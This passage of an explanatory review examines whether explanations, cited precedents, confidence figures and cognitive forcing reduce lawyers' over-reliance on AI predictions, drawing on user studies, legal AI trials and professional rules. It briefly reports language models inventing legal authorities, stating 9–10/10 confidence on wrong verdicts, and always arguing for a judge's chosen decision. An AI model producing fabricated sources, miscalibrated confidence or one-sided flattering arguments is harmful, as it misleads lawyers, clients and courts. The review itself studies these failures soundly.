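In small and medium-sized mazes, people accepted as many wrong suggestions with a line marking the suggested route as without it. In the largest mazes, the line reduced over-reliance. Those mazes take a long time to solve, but people can quickly check whether the line crosses a wall. Explanations that were easier to check reduced over-reliance more. A harder version gave the route in words ("left, up, right, up"), which people had to trace on the maze themselves. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

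Legal analysis is hard, so a lawyer has much to gain from an explanation that is easy to check. Some parts of a case-based explanation are fairly easy to check. If a program predicts that the company will win the valve case because the competitor signed a nondisclosure agreement, the lawyer can look for the signature and will know the explanation is wrong if there isn't one.

Some errors in an explanation are hard for a lawyer to spot. An explanation that omits a disclosure to outsiders looks complete, and she would have to read the whole file to notice the omission. To judge whether security measures make up for that disclosure, she has to do most of the legal work herself. A page of fluent reasoning from a language model is probably also hard to check.

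Lawyers also have more at stake than the participants in the maze studies, who earned $4 for 20 minutes, and this should make lawyers check more. But an hour of a lawyer's time is expensive, which should make them check less. Both points are inferences from the maze studies, in which nobody was practising law.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to legal work. They gave 208 people claims to check, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it takes to build. An AI rated each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. Participants could read the two documents behind the verdict before choosing whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

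| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Gap in percentage points | 37 | 39 | 37 |
| Participants who opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in acceptance between the groups were not statistically significant. Explanations didn't help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, but they didn't clearly increase over-reliance either. Warren and colleagues think easy access to the evidence made up for the differences between explanations. But people who got explanations opened fewer documents, and in law the details that undermine an argument are often in the document rather than the summary.

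### Similar cases as explanations

People tend to like explanations that cite similar cases. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson asked 89 people to rate predictions of whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. With each prediction, participants saw the most similar earlier drinker, sometimes with a list of similarities and differences. In another version, they saw both the most similar drinker who was over the limit and the most similar one who was under it.

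People rated explanations with a second, opposing case about 0.3 points less convincing on a 5-point scale than explanations with only one case, and they trusted the system less. The lower trust may be a good result, because about half the predictions were wrong. But the study measured opinions, not whether anyone accepted a wrong prediction. It also does not show whether the opposing case lowered trust more when the prediction was wrong.

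*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reviews two experiments that did measure decisions. In one, people predicted incomes. Explanations with similar examples made them more accurate than people without AI, but only when the AI was right. In the other, people made decisions about stocks. When the AI was wrong but stated high confidence, they over-relied on it more if it showed examples than if it showed important features or rules.

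These results suggest that programs like Prakken and Ratsma's could mislead lawyers, because they can often find a close precedent even for a wrong prediction. Lawyers may be better than other people at attacking such a precedent, since their training consists largely of distinguishing cases. But they are also used to treating precedents as reasons for a decision, so the explanations could make them either more critical or more trusting.

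### What researchers have measured on lawyers

Most experiments on AI and legal work test whether AI makes the work better or faster. Choi and Schwarcz (2023) reported in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* that GPT-4 helped law students with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. Newer tools did better. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students to work with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and they raised productivity in five of six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%.

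Another trial tested whether AI stops lawyers from thinking for themselves. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz gave about 100 upper-level students four tasks:

1. Summarise the legal rules in a set of materials. Half the students used AI for this.
2. Answer multiple-choice questions about the materials without AI.
3. Apply the rules to a client's problem in a memo, also without AI.
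4. Revise the memo with AI.

The students who had used AI in the first task did better in the third, although the researchers had expected them to absorb less of the law and so do worse. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that these students had written better summaries, and that their advantage disappeared once the researchers took the quality of the summaries into account. The students had also been told to check the AI's summary against the sources and ask follow-up questions, which not every lawyer does.

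When students revised memos with AI in the last task, weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with about 20 minutes left deferred too much to the AI and missed small changes that made their writing less precise, but calls this speculation. A simpler possibility is that some of the best memos probably scored well partly by luck, so their scores would tend to fall on a second grading anyway. Every student used AI for the revision, so there is no comparison group that revised without it.

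None of these trials counted how many wrong outputs the students accepted, but senior lawyers do worry about lawyers accepting AI's mistakes. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* describes interviews with 16 leaders of commercial law firms in late 2025. The consultancy Positive Group concluded from them that dependence on AI was impairing judgment, especially among junior lawyers. Ben Allgrove of Baker McKenzie recommended treating AI "like a junior lawyer by checking it, questioning it". The interviews are evidence of what these 16 leaders believe, but they can't show how often junior lawyers accept mistakes or whether explanations affect this.

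The experiments that come closest each lack something:

| Experiment | Participants | Counted accepted mistakes? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Online workers | Yes | Path through a maze |
| Warren and colleagues | Online workers | Yes | Reasons in prose |
| Evaluators described by iStart | Experienced evaluators | Yes | Narrative |
| Gates and colleagues | Mostly people with a technical background | No, only ratings | Similar cases |
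| Minnesota trial | Law students | No, only quality of work | Whatever the AI wrote |

No published experiment appears to have compared how often lawyers accept wrong predictions of case outcomes with and without case-based explanations, so it is unknown whether precedents make lawyers more critical of a prediction.

Such an experiment would need only about 60 decisions on wrong predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in over-reliance from 70% to 90%. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% would take nearly 300 per group. Each lawyer could review several predictions, but the experiment would then need somewhat more decisions, because decisions by the same person are not fully independent. The lawyers should also record their own prediction before seeing the model's, so that researchers can separate mistakes adopted from the model from mistakes the lawyers would have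 made anyway.

### Deciding before seeing the prediction

A lawyer who writes down her own estimate, say 40%, before seeing the AI's prediction of 78% can compare the two. If she sees the 78% first, it may pull her estimate upwards, an effect called anchoring. Having her write down an estimate first is an example of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept an answer. Other examples are making them wait for the AI's answer or its explanation.

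Vasconcelos and colleagues report that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance in an earlier experiment, but people also accepted fewer of the AI's correct answers. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. Cau and Spano say other studies question the benefit. When people answer first and then revise, their accuracy may improve because they move towards the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, rather than because they think more carefully.

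Deciding first can also backfire if the lawyer then asks the tool only for arguments that support her decision. John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li, whom Nielsen and colleagues cite, studied judges in Shenzhen who decided a case and then had a language model write the justification. The model always argued for the judge's decision, which made errors in those arguments easy to overlook. A tool could guard against this by asking for the lawyer's estimate and then showing her the best argument against it.

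### Arguments for both sides

HYPO presented precedents for each side and left the decision to the user. Warren and colleagues describe a modern version of this idea called evaluative AI, in which the system presents evidence for and against each possible outcome instead of recommending one. Without a recommendation to accept, a lawyer has to compare the arguments herself.

The evidence from other fields is mixed. In the pub study, the opposing case lowered people's ratings. Gates and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues, which found that opposing cases helped when people thought a recommendation was wrong but made little difference overall. Gates and colleagues suggest that experts in a more complex field might make better use of opposing cases. Law is a good candidate, because lawyers expect an opponent to cite cases against them.

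Given the low ratings, a vendor that chose its display by customer satisfaction would probably remove the opposing precedent, while one that chose its display to reduce over-reliance might keep it. Buyers could ask whether the vendor tested for satisfaction or over-reliance.

Arguments for both sides also take longer to read, and they can make a one-sided case look balanced. If a tenant has no real argument, a language model will still write one. A program that searches for precedents can instead report that it found none for the tenant.

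### Precedents to open

A citation helps a lawyer check a claim only if the lawyer reads the source. In earlier studies reviewed by Warren and colleagues, AI answers came with links to outside sources, and people opened them only 10% to 28% of the time. In Warren and colleagues' own experiment, the documents opened in the same window, and 64% of participants read both documents for every claim. The tasks differed in other ways, but needing fewer clicks probably helped.

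Two short documents are easier to read than two court opinions. A legal tool could open a precedent at the relevant passage and show it next to the corresponding facts of the new case. In the valve case, the lawyer would see the confidentiality clause from precedent A beside the one her client signed. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) proposes a similar tool for judgments against defendants who never responded to a claim. It would make a separate recommendation on each legal requirement, quote the filings behind it, and flag the cases most likely to contain errors.

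Quotations make it easy to check what the tool found, but not what it missed. Nielsen and colleagues therefore recommend showing the full document with the important parts highlighted, so that readers can skim and still have the rest in front of them. The highlighting experiments with law students support this recommendation for finding facts quickly, but not for catching wrong predictions.

They also criticise chat windows, which give one answer without showing how much it would vary if the user asked again. They suggest showing several answers side by side and marking where the answers agree. A lawyer who saw five answers with three different leading precedents would know that none of them was a safe choice. The lawyer could conclude less from five identical answers, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

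### Stated uncertainty

The simplest way to warn lawyers that a prediction may be wrong is to show the model's confidence as a number. Warren and colleagues found that people rely more on an AI when it shows high confidence, and so did Cau and Spano. In the fact-checking experiment, participants accepted 63% of verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. The researchers had chosen the claims so that right and wrong verdicts were balanced across both levels, so the certainty shown gave no information about whether a verdict was right.

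A confidence figure therefore helps only if it is calibrated, which is doubtful for language models. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports that models gave wrong legal verdicts while rating their own confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. A lawyer who checked only the answers marked as uncertain would miss those mistakes.

Telling a lawyer why a prediction is uncertain might be more useful than giving her a number. "The prediction is uncertain because no precedent has compared these two factors" shows her what to research. In the fact-checking experiment, over-reliance was lowest with this kind of explanation, at 32%, but the difference from the other two versions could be due to chance. Some participants also found these explanations contradictory and confusing. The reasons came from matching and conflicting phrases in the documents, a crude way to find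 out why a question is hard. Factor-based programs can do better because they can identify the issue that the precedents don't settle.

Of these designs, precedents that open at the relevant passage have the best support, because people used evidence when it was easy to reach. Arguments for both sides fit legal work most naturally but have not been tested on legal decisions. A confidence figure is easy to add but is the most likely to mislead.

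### The duty to check

Lawyers have to verify AI output however the tool presents it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies the association's model rules of professional conduct to generative AI. Under the opinion, a lawyer may use such a tool as a starting point but may not leave professional judgment to it. How much she must verify depends on the tool and the task. She should also consult the client if the output will influence an important decision, and the opinion's example is evaluating likely litigation outcomes. The opinion is guidance, and each state sets the binding rules.

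Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. High-risk systems include those that help courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, as well as similar tools for alternative dispute resolution. They do not include a predictor that a private lawyer uses to advise a client. These duties were originally to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. That proposal may have been adopted since.

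Knowing a system's risks may not stop people from relying on it too much. Stetson University (2026) describes an experiment with a business simulation game in which people kept relying on a support system although its errors were easy to notice. In a survey in India by John and colleagues, 82% of respondents knew that submitting invented cases to a court could lead to punishment for contempt, but 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) cites a database that had recorded 1,598 cases of submissions with invented sources by July 2026, years after the first sanctions.

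The maze studies may explain why rules have a limited effect. A sanction gives lawyers more reason to check, as higher pay did for participants, but it doesn't make checking easier. A rule would probably work better if it also required vendors to show where each factor and precedent came from.

### Should lawyers avoid generative tools?

Some scholars think that neither duties nor better screens are enough. In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) argues for strong restraint in using generative AI for legal work, because language models sometimes invent facts and authorities, and their fluent, human-sounding text discourages lawyers from questioning it. Each risk makes the other worse, because a false explanation hides how the model reached its answer, and a lawyer who trusts the explanation doesn't check it. Legal rights to an explanation and to human oversight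 would then have little practical effect.

Judges can be too trusting as well. According to the R Street Institute, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations and misstated outcomes. Nielsen and colleagues write that judges may turn to language models mainly in hard cases, where judges are least certain and the models are most likely to fail.

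One reply is that people make mistakes too. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated an experiment in which professional judges had followed the law in only 52% of simulated cases, and a GPT model reached the legally correct result in all of them. This is a strong result where the law has a clear answer, but applying the law is a different task from predicting judges. If real judges followed the law only 52% of the time, a model that always followed it would predict their decisions little better than chance.

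The trials with law students are a second argument against avoiding such tools. Students did better work with AI, and Vincent AI did not increase the number of invented sources. Lawyers who avoided these tools would lose those gains, and their clients would pay for the extra hours. However, the trials measured the quality of legal work in which a lawyer can check each claim against a source, whereas a prediction can't be checked against the outcome until the court decides.

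The argument also applies less to IBP and similar programs, which don't generate text freely and so can't invent a precedent, although lawyers can still trust them too much. And Gultekin-Várkonyi objects only to routine use without effective means of human scrutiny. A lawyer who asks a language model for arguments can scrutinise its output by opening every case it cites and discarding what she can't confirm. If she instead adopts its 78% figure because the accompanying page reads well, she isn't scrutinising it, and she would lose little by ignoring the figure and relying on her own estimate.
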